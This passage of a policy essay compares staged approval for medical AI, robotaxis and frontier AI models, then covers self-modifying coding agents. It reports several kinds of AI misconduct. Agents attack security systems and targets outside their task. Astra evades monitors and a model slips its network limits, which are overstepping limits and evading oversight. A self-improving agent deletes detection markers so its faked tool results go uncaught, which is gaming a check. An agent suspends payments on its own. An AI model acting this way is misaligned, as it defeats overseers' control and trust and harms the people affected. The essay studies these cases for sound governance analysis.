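How much of the count to keep after an update should depend on what the update can affect. A new payment page doesn't affect the medical decision, so the count can continue. A new guideline for one drug should restart the count for that drug. If Doctronic retrains or replaces the model, the count should restart for every drug, because the old cases no longer show how the system behaves.

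The company could save some work by running old cases through the new model. If the new version decides differently in 60 of 3,000 cases, physicians can study those 60 instead of all 3,000. This tests the decision but not the interview before it, because old files already contain the answers to the old version's questions. If the new version fails to ask about bleeding, the answer will still be in the file, and the test will miss the fault. Physicians should therefore go back to approving live renewals before they are issued for a while, even after a good result on old cases.

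Frequent updates also limit how far review can fall. If physicians check *r* cases a month and each version lasts *T* months, a clean record for one version can show only that the error rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{rT}$$

With 500 checked cases a month and a new model every quarter, the limit is 0.2%, and no version will reach 0.1%. To get there, the company would have to keep each model for six months or have physicians check twice as many cases. If physicians check only a tenth of the renewals, the limit rises to 2%.

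Some updates cannot wait for such a schedule. If researchers discover a dangerous interaction between two common drugs, Doctronic should add the warning the same day. It can do this safely if physicians go back to approving each affected renewal before it is issued, until the new version has built up its own record.

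## How are self-driving cars authorised when their software keeps changing?

For self-driving cars, California also reduces human supervision in steps as a system builds up a record. A maker first tests its cars with a driver ready to take over, then without one, and only then opens a service to the public. The maker keeps changing the driving software throughout.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three permits. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, but these do not change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

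### What each permit requires

The table lists the main requirements for ordinary cars, taken from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Evidence the maker needs | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case, and $5 million of insurance or similar cover | Test on public roads with a trained driver in the driver's seat, without charging passengers |
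| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of automated driving under the first permit, with an assessment of the data, and a safety case | Test with the driver's seat empty, still without charging |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, reports of crashes, hard braking and breakdowns in traffic, and a safety case | Offer the vehicles or rides to the public |

The required 50,000 miles mainly show whether the cars can cope with ordinary traffic in the area. They provide little evidence about serious crashes. If a maker's cars complete them without a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, by the same 3/*n* formula that applies to prescriptions. To show that a fleet causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the maker would need 300 million miles without one, and its software would change many times before the fleet had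 driven that far.

For rarer dangers, the DMV relies on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The maker has to consider what happens when a part fails and how the system could do something dangerous while working as designed. The case must also cover the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the case and can ask outside experts to help review it. Under the older rules, summarised in CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker certified that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe. Makers still have to certify this, but they must now also explain why they believe the vehicle is safe.

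California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the other changes. Makers can now apply to run heavy trucks, which need 500,000 miles at each stage. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area or hours without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the maker when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The maker must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

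### Which changes need a new decision

A maker with a deployment permit must apply to amend it before making any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

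For an ordinary car, the maker must also drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. A software update is not itself one of the seven changes, so the maker can replace the driving software as often as it likes, provided the new version does not cause one of those changes or add automated functions that the maker has not disclosed.

California even requires some updates. The maker must certify that it will update the system when safety requires it, and before any new traffic law takes effect. If a customer owns the car, the maker must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the safety, legal and map updates the maker has tested and released. The DMV therefore controls where and when the cars drive and monitors the results, but leaves the software largely to the maker.

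This is a sensible division of work, because an agency that had to approve every update would delay urgent repairs. But it depends on good data about each version. Makers report each vehicle's mileage every quarter and any crashes by federal deadlines. They do not have to break down the mileage by software version, although the DMV can ask which version a car was running after an incident. A bad release could therefore go unnoticed in a good quarterly average. Adding the version to the mileage report would largely solve this.

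### How California suspended Cruise

In August 2023, the commission authorised two companies, including the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The city had asked for safety requirements before any such expansion. A Cruise car ran over a pedestrian within two months of the authorisation.

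California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the collision, which happened at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October. Another vehicle hit the pedestrian, who fell into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, the video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, because it said the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and Cruise had misrepresented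 safety information.

The commission quickly suspended Cruise's passenger permit as well. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*), so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step. The DMV's suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get its permit back. It could ask for a hearing, but this would not put the order on hold. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

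The DMV acted 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it saw the full video, while the FDA took about four years to get Makena off the market after the drug's trial failed. The DMV could act quickly because the law let it suspend a permit before holding a hearing. It still lost ten days because it depended on the company for the evidence.

The 2026 rules only partly fix this. Each car must have a recorder that keeps sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but this requirement would not cover the Cruise car's attempt to pull over, which came after the collision. The DMV can demand further video, and the maker must explain in its safety case how it collects crash data. Requiring the recorder to also keep a minute or two of data from after the impact would be a cheap improvement.

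### An update that made Waymo's cars pass school buses

Waymo, the other company authorised in San Francisco, also operates in other states. In 2025 it introduced a fault into its whole driverless fleet with one software update and fixed it with another.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, the release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. The fault came from the combination of the new prediction method and the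 old feature, much as the housing service's February model did harm only in combination with April's deadline.

The software release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes. The federal agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

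Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to hold a formal recall, and it filed the report on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car. No car went back to a workshop, and Waymo had no other owners to notify because it owned all the cars. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions caused by it.

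The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally. The district reported another case two days later. The investigators had not determined the cause of either case when they published this account in March.

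On 12 January, at least, the software stopped for the bus and requested assistance, so the update may well have removed the original fault. But the service also includes the people who respond to those requests, and a software recall does not retrain them.

A strong overall safety record doesn't rule out specific faults, such as illegally passing school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that is right, it is an average over many releases and situations, so it doesn't show a parent in Austin whether the current release is safe at the bus stop.

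### Would a smaller release have helped?

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to part of the fleet first. Suppose that the new version would cause *r* illegal passes a day if every car had it, that a share *f* of the cars get it, and that the company needs to see *k* cases before it recognises a pattern. If the correction then takes *t* days, the expected total is

$$N = k + f\,r\,t$$

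The smaller release reduces only the number of cases that happen while engineers work on the correction. It does not reduce *k*, because the company still has to see the same number of cases.

Waymo's 12 citations fell within 50 days, or about one every four days. If a company notices a fault after three cases (*k* = 3) and takes another 40 days to fix it (*t* = 40), releasing the software to the whole fleet leads to about 13 illegal passes, while releasing it to a tenth of the fleet leads to about 4. However, the first three cases would take 120 days to appear in the smaller release, instead of 12. Few companies would wait four months before completing a release, and one that waited only a month would probably have noticed nothing wrong. A maker learns more about rare situations, such as school-bus stops, by testing every version in simulation, provided someone has thought to include those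 situations.

### Approving the maker's process

California's list of seven changes would not have caught the August release. The United Nations rules apply a broader test to each update. Many countries use *type approval*, in which an authority approves a model of vehicle and the maker can then sell copies of it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers what happens when the maker later changes the software. It is meant to keep the software compliant with the approval throughout the vehicle's life, according to Zastrow's (2021) presentation for the carmaker Stellantis.

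Under the regulation, the authority assesses the maker's *software update management system* as well as the vehicle. The maker needs procedures for recording which versions are in which vehicles, identifying the software relevant to the approval, and checking how systems depend on each other. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System (SUMS)* adds that the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the maker must assess whether each update, including those a workshop installs by cable, affects the approval or requires an extension.

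An identification number links each vehicle to its approved software. The maker defines this number, so it is weaker evidence of which software a vehicle is running than a content hash would be. The maker is also the first to judge whether an update matters. Anyone judging Waymo's August release would have had to foresee that a new way of predicting traffic could make a car pass a school bus.

The UN body for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, UN News (2026) reports. They must also write a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor the vehicles in use. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting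 group, said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Approving a process suits software better than approving each version, because one audit can cover hundreds of updates. But a maker with a good process can still release a bad update. Waymo had field monitoring, a safety committee and a safety board, and still sent a faulty update to its whole fleet in August. It then used the same process to find the cause and correct every car within two months. Auditors should therefore check results as well as procedures, for example how many of the last fifty updates made something worse and how long each fault lasted. Governments also do not fully trust each other's audits. Another record from GlobalAutoRegs shows that several delegations in UN talks on the software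 rules opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates.

### Which of these conditions does general-purpose AI lack?

Staged permission works fairly well for robotaxis because regulators can measure how much the cars drive, see many of their failures, limit where they go and stop them. General-purpose AI models only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Robotaxis in California | General-purpose AI models |
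|---|---|---|
| A useful measure of use | Miles driven by each vehicle | Requests, which may be trivial or dangerous |
| Failures that outsiders can see | Crashes, police notices and cameras on buses | Often none, if the user trusts a wrong answer |
| Enforced limits on use | Approved roads, speeds and hours | Filters and terms of use, while customers choose the task |
| A way to stop every copy | The company can keep its fleet off the road | Possible for hosted models, but not for published weights |

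The lack of limits causes the most trouble because the other measures depend on having them. A million miles driven on San Francisco's streets are evidence of how a car will perform there, but a million requests for help with emails are almost no evidence of how the same model would handle a benefits claim. A regulator therefore can't combine such requests into a record that justifies wider use.

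Stopping a hosted model is technically easy, but the consequences are much wider than those of suspending a robotaxi fleet. When California suspended Cruise, people in San Francisco could take another taxi. If a regulator switched off a model that hospitals, banks and benefits agencies all used, it would interrupt services unrelated to the fault. The regulator would need a way to stop one use of the model while the others continued, and the model's developer may not know what each customer uses it for.

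A narrow service built on such a model is easier to license in stages, because the benefits agency can count the claims it handles and cap their number. But its failures are harder to see than a robotaxi's. If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus, a camera on the bus records it the same morning, whereas someone wrongly refused benefits may take months to appeal, or never appeal.

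## Do AI developers' own staged releases amount to staged approval?

No regulator licenses general-purpose AI models in stages, but some developers release their own models that way. They follow safety frameworks, which are published policies on what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

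Under a framework, the company names a level of dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards a model at that level needs. Someone at the company then decides whether the model can go ahead.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer has used it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

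OpenAI first runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, since an attacker might do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision.

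OpenAI's framework also applies to some changes after release, such as a significant new feature or an update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable. In one respect it is stricter than the EU's test for a substantial modification, because OpenAI cannot avoid a new review just by planning the change.

### Astra reaches the highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time, to its model Astra. The company was already tightening its security because agents running on its other models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

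| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Its safeguards must improve before it scales up further | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The new requirements for the large run are in place | Restarts the run |
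| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Prepares to release it |
| 3 September | | Releases Astra, with advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the September decision. With expert testers, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

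OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would still have a chance of

$$1 - 0.915^5 \approx 36\%$$

of getting through at least once. This overstates the danger, because OpenAI also uses software that blocks harmful requests and monitors suspicious accounts. But it is a good reason to limit the strongest functions to people OpenAI has vetted.

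OpenAI slowed down, which hurt its research, but it did not follow the order set out in its framework. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and smaller-scale work on Astra had continued.

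OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" does not mean "has reached", or that the controls it introduced on 7 August were the safeguards the framework called for. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody outside the company was responsible for judging them. In 2025, a critic had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

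### What outside testers found

In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that behaves most as its developers intend.

The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a different test. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found its behaviour concerning because it also attacked targets that its output had described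 as real.

Both results can be right. OpenAI built its test around the July break-in and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so Astra may have improved most in situations that resembled the known failure. The institute published its result 25 days after the release. Under an approval system, a regulator would have wanted to understand the disagreement before approving the release.

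OpenAI itself published some unfavourable results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of the safeguards for the release.

### Wider access, and one refusal

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for finding and exploiting security flaws, resembles staged approval in that OpenAI started with a few testers and planned to extend advanced access to more people doing defensive security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to selected customers on 5 November and planned to extend access to every approved customer in its programme within weeks.

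*Path to Astra* gives no number of uses, error rate or waiting period that would justify each extension. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has a similar gap, but it fixes the size of each phase, and the state can end the pilot. OpenAI can widen access whenever it thinks the evidence is good enough.

OpenAI has also shown that it can refuse to release a model. In late September, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope.

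This decision is good evidence that the gate is a real constraint, since the company gave up a new product shortly before its annual developer conference. But Jain called the bar "extremely high" without giving a number, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether a later version has passed the same test. OpenAI plans to build future versions on the same base model.

OpenAI has since added more safety reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. In September, the company had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one got around its network restrictions, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese news site IT之家.

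### Anthropic changes its commitment to pause

A company can change a framework it wrote for itself. In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment in February.

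Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, strong protection against model theft by hostile states is now a recommendation to the industry.

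A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Let *r* be the risk from letting people use the developer's under-protected model, *r<sub>c</sub>* the risk if the same people used a competitor's, and *m* the share of them who would switch during a pause. The pause increases the immediate risk only if

$$m\,r_c > r$$

If the competitor's model is one and a half times as risky, the pause raises the risk by 20% when 80% of users switch and lowers it by 25% when half do. Many customers might stay with the company's previous model, which would make *m* small. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's longer-term worry about losing influence and the pause's value as a warning, which Williams and Freund think could have prompted governments or other companies to act.

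Anthropic's other reason is that a company, itself included, has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences may produce more honest reports, but it also means that a company can report high risk without having to stop anything.

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the change, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report also covers models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. The old commitment was weaker than many people thought, since a footnote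 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had not adopted similar ones.

OpenAI has a comparable exception, which lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Version 3.0 also moved a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In an adaptive pathway, moving a trigger this far would require evidence that the earlier one was unnecessary. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to its change log. Not every revision loosened it. The April update gave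 the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside review of Risk Reports, according to Anthropic.

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. So a company may pause without having promised to, but nobody can rely on it to do so next time.

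### How this compares with a regulator's approval

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | The FDA and California's DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company, which can change it | Legislators and the agency |
| Who tests | The company, with some outside testers | Mostly the maker, to the agency's requirements |
| Who can refuse | The company's own leadership or board | The agency |
| What the public sees | Reports that the company writes and edits | Official decisions and summaries, without trade secrets |
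| What happens on breach | Internal investigation and public criticism | Suspension, withdrawal or seizure |

Staged releases differ least from staged approval in who does the testing, since drug makers also run their own trials and robotaxi companies count their own miles. But under staged approval, an agency sets requirements that the maker can't change and looks at the results before the product goes on sale. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests only if the company thinks a model needs them and they are "available and feasible".

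AI companies sometimes publish more than regulators do. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor, while the European Medicines Agency kept the details of its adaptive pathways pilot confidential. But a company can stop volunteering such information, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

The most important feature of staged approval is that an independent body can refuse it. California could suspend Cruise's permits even though Cruise wanted to keep driving. OpenAI also releases models in stages, but without independent approval. If its chief executive had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra, only its board could have reversed the decision under the framework.

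### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice specifies the details, including safety and security reports. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026).

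These laws borrow much from the companies' frameworks, but they do not make every promise in them enforceable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework can go beyond those legal duties. Anthropic also keeps its compliance document separate. A company could therefore break or weaken its own more ambitious framework and still comply with the law.

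None of these laws makes a developer wait for a government's permission before each release. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September doesn't either. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

The companies have also volunteered to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent testers who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this in September and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). These evaluators could see a model long before its release, an advantage over testers who get access for a few weeks. They would still need the right to publish their findings, and someone would need the power to act on them.

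### The case for an approval agency

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company earns more with the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies that are behind have even more reason to take risks. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute also wants independent, government-approved regulators to check developers' safety work.

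Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports part of this. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Scripps News reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and risk assessments that include models used only inside AI companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei means his proposals as a minimum, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

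A rule that applies to every developer in a market is also the best answer to Anthropic's argument about competitors, because it lets a careful company pause without losing customers there to a careless one. It does not help with competitors abroad, which is why opponents warn that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. CBS News quotes the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks the companies themselves should manage the risks.

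An agency would first have to decide what it is approving, because OpenAI can retrain GPT-6.1 Astra, connect it to new tools or build a different product on the same base model. The agency would also need a rule for which changes require new approval, and the EU's experience with "substantial modification" suggests that such a rule would be hard to write. A plan for changes made in advance, like those for medical devices, could cover routine retraining but not an unexpected jump in ability.

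Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 involved models it was still training or testing. An agency that waited for a developer to apply to sell a model would miss dangers at that stage, so it would also have to license dangerous training and internal use, much as California licenses road tests of self-driving cars.

No one has a settled test for the agency to apply, either. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the company's future thresholds. It instead recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that the risk is low, much like a safety case for a driverless car. An agency can judge such an argument only if its staff understand the models about as well as the developers do, and developers can pay people with that expertise more.

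Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. If an agency had taken 90 days, Astra would have come out on 5 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker classed as serious. While defenders wait for a model like this, attackers may find the same flaws by other means.

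These difficulties are reasons to start narrowly. An agency could require permission only for models at or near the Critical level, and use the capability and safeguard reports that OpenAI already writes for its own advisory group. The agency would make few decisions a year at first, so it would have time to consider each one carefully. A failure to respond should not count as approval, for the same reason that default approval is a bad idea in the proposed SANDBOX Act.

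The agency could not rely on developers to report which models are Critical, because a developer that reported one would now face a delay. Anthropic saw that problem in its own policy, where the only penalty was self-imposed. The agency would need the right to test any advanced model, including one that the developer describes as harmless or does not plan to sell.

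## Can these designs cover agents and systems that modify themselves?

Most of the designs so far assume that a person decides when a system changes and knows roughly what the change is. That assumption failed in November, when the housing-support agent revised its own instructions and suspended payments to several hundred people. Some research systems go further and rewrite their own program code.

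### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model stays the same throughout, so the agent can change only the code around it, which researchers call the scaffold or harness. Each round has five steps:

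1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
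5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Later agents can then build on it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that was not used in the run. With it, the first agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the best agent solved 59.5%.

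Picking the best of many agents exaggerates how good the winner is, because some of its score is luck. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50% chance of solving any task and each tried 60 tasks, the luckiest would score about 66% on average. The Polyglot results show a sign of this, since the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used during the run but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. A regulator should therefore ask for the winner's results on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

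### How an agent gamed its own measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the agents. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test program when it hadn't, and made up the results.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for using real tools and not imitating tool calls.

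One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still make up results, but without the markers the detector could not catch them. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

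They could see what the agent had done because the archive kept every code change. A regulator that saw only the scores would have preferred the agent that cheated. The same problem could affect any signpost that depends on code the system can edit. If the housing agent could change how it counts successful appeals, a falling count should not reassure the regulator.

### What the 2026 successors achieved

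The original system usually shows an agent one of its failures and asks it to improve. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents compare more evidence. An agent can look at its results on several tasks, which helps it tell a lasting weakness from a one-off mistake, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task.

Their system raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. That is higher than the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, which they estimate to be more than a hundred times larger. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much of the progress since 2025 comes from better models, as Qwen started at 50.8% and the original agent at 14.2%. But the gain from the scaffold is also large, and the EU's compute test for modified models would miss it, because nobody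 trained the model further and so the compute for the modification was zero.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can edit their own improvement procedure. In the original system, fixed code tells an agent how to look for its next improvement, but a hyperagent can rewrite that code too. The researchers kept control of the tests and, in their main experiments, of the rule for choosing parents.

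Hyperagents also improved at tasks other than coding. The best agents typically reached 71% accuracy at predicting which papers a scientific conference had accepted, compared with 63% for a human-designed system. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

The most important experiment for a regulator tested whether the ability to improve carries over to new work. The researchers gave hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At first they scored zero, just like new agents, so a regulator that tested both systems on the first day would have found no difference between them. After fifty rounds, the improvement procedure developed on the earlier tasks had produced agents that scored 63%, while the new procedure had still produced nothing useful.

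The advantage was mainly a head start. After both kinds kept rewriting their improvement procedures for 200 rounds, they ended at 64% and 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the *Hyperagents* results come from fixed tasks and unchanging language models, and do not establish that improvement can accelerate without limit.

### Changes to code, weights and memory

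The Darwin Gödel Machine produces separate versions, so a tester can stop and examine any of them. Other systems change while they work. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent develops its own tools during a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own program as it runs.

A system can also update the weights of its language model with data it generates. These changes are harder to review than changes to code, because an engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line but can't read the difference between two sets of weights.

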